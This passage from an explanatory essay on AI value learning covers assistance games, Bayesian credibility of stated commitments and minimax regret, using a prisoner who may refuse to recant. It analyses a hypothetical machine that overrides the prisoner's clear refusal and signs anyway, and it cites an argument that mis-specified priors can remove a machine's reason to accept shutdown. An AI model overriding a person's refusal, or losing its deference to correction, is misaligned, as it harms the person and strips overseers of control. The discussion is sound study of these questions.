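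In simulation, the revised starting beliefs beat the standard method by 13 per cent on average after five questions, and by 30.8 per cent in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective. But the researchers had told the robot which features the earlier teaching had missed, so the study does not show how well people do when the robot misidentifies those features.

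With this method, researchers would skip the prisoner's ten thousand cautious days and ask about the conflict between faith and life. But this works only if faith is already on the list of features and a language model rates it as relevant. Models seldom treated religion as relevant when people asked them everyday ethical questions, so this safeguard could remove the feature that matters without anyone noticing.

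In simulation, Merker and colleagues also found that when the earlier teaching had missed only one feature, telling people to consider only that feature helped at first but then made the results worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. If the system asked a prisoner only about his faith, his answers could show that he cherishes it, but not whether he cherishes it more than his life.

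### When to believe a stated commitment

The prisoner may have already said that he would rather die than renounce. How much this should move a forecast depends on who else would say it:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement | faith outweighs life) / P(statement | life outweighs faith)

Suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent probability that a person puts faith first. If 90 per cent of people who put faith first would say so, and 30 per cent of everyone else would too, the statement raises that probability only to about 3 per cent. Survey answers about dying for one's family are weak evidence for the same reason, because people risk nothing by giving them. But if a court imposes a heavy fine for the statement, so that only 0.5 per cent of the others still make it, and those who put faith first are undeterred, the statement raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 65 per cent.

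A statement that is risky to make is more credible only if the risk deters bluffers more than people who mean it. What the speaker hopes to gain also matters. If a court prefers to avoid making martyrs and releases anyone who seems sure to refuse to recant, every prisoner has a reason to sound sure. A patient's private instruction to a doctor to withhold blood is usually better evidence, because she gains nothing by bluffing and may die if the doctor believes her. A threatened head of state's statements are among the weakest evidence, because the leader may benefit from seeming ready to die.

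A bluff can also become true. Imagine a man who would lose 8 by renouncing, and so refuses only 12 per cent of the time. He vows in front of his congregation never to give in, and the shame of breaking the vow adds 3 to that loss, so he now refuses 73 per cent of the time. An observer who correctly judged that he was exaggerating when he spoke would wrongly expect him to renounce at his trial.

A recantation made under pressure is weak evidence that a prisoner doesn't put faith first, and it becomes weaker as the court becomes more frightening. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that a prisoner puts faith first. If 12 per cent of devout men and all others would sign a recantation, a signature should lower the observer's confidence to 52 per cent. If the court's methods would make 70 per cent of devout men sign, a signature should lower it only to 86 per cent.

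The prisoner's fellow believers can exert pressure too. A patient may sign a refusal card because her congregation expects it and tell a nurse something different when they are alone. It makes sense to ask her in private, more than once, and with the consequences explained, though privacy won't help if she believes her family will learn her answer.

### Acting when the model may be wrong

A machine that acts for someone has to choose even if it is unsure what that person values. Suppose the prisoner is too ill to appear in court, and a machine can sign or refuse in his name. It can also ask him first, but he then spends another night in the cell, which counts as a loss of 0.5. For simplicity, assume that he answers reliably and that he loses nothing by renouncing if he values his life more than his faith.

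| What the machine does | Loss if life outweighs faith | Loss if faith outweighs life |
|---|---|---|
| Signs at once | 0 | 12 |
| Refuses at once | 10 | 10 |
| Asks, then does as he says | 0.5 | 10.5 |

If the machine minimises expected loss, it asks only when the probability that faith outweighs life is between 25 and 95 per cent. At 1 per cent it signs without asking, because its expected loss is 0.12 if it signs and 0.6 if it asks.

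The machine could instead choose the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest, a rule called minimax regret. Signing can fall short by 2 and refusing by 10, while asking falls short by 0.5 under either hypothesis, so the machine asks, however unlikely the faith hypothesis seems. But the rule gives a far-fetched hypothesis as much influence as a sensible one, so adding hypotheses can make the machine's choices worse here too. If somebody added the hypothesis that being asked would torment the prisoner, a harm of 20, the machine would go back to signing.

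In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed a general model of a machine that stays unsure of its objective. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, though it is now better known as an assistance game. The person and the machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person's actions are evidence about that reward, so the machine has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

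Suppose the machine is about to sign and the prisoner shakes his head. Like a refusal in court, this makes a machine that started with a 1 per cent prior on faith almost certain that he values faith above life. Signing now has an expected loss of 11.9 and refusing to sign a loss of 10, so the machine stops without needing to be programmed to obey.

This deference can fail because it depends on the machine's hypotheses. If the machine gives faith a prior of zero, it can interpret the headshake only as a frightened man's mistake, so it signs. Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that errors of this general kind can remove a machine's reason to let people shut it down. The machine also signs if the prior is one in a million, because faith still looks unlikely after a single headshake and signing has an expected loss of only 0.23. A second refusal would change the result, but the machine signs after the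 first.

Consulting more machines does not help if they share the same model. A hundred copies would all classify the refusal as a mistake, and their agreement would provide no more evidence than one copy's judgment. More learning does not necessarily help either, because a machine that has become certain of a false hypothesis will assign no value to asking questions.

One reply is to give some prior probability to values the model doesn't list. After the headshake, a catch-all hypothesis with a 5 per cent prior would have nearly all the probability. But to act on it, the machine needs information about what is good for the prisoner as well as how often such men refuse, so the designer has to build in the assumption that people's unexplained choices usually serve their own ends. Another reply is to have the machine stop whenever no hypothesis fits the person's behaviour, as Bobu and colleagues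 suggest for shared tasks. That works in the cell, where the paper can wait until morning, but not for a patient who is bleeding to death.

A designer can also give the machine a rule that it must never override a clear refusal, whatever it calculates. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues showed in 2017 that a robot which infers what an imperfect person wants can do better than one which follows every order literally, but they still suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. The Ontario court took a similar view of the Witness's signed card.

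Such a rule protects the devout man whatever the machine infers about him. It would also let the man who mistook the paper for a confession die needlessly, since his refusal looks just as clear. The rule can avoid this by requiring the machine to make sure he understands the paper and then ask him again.
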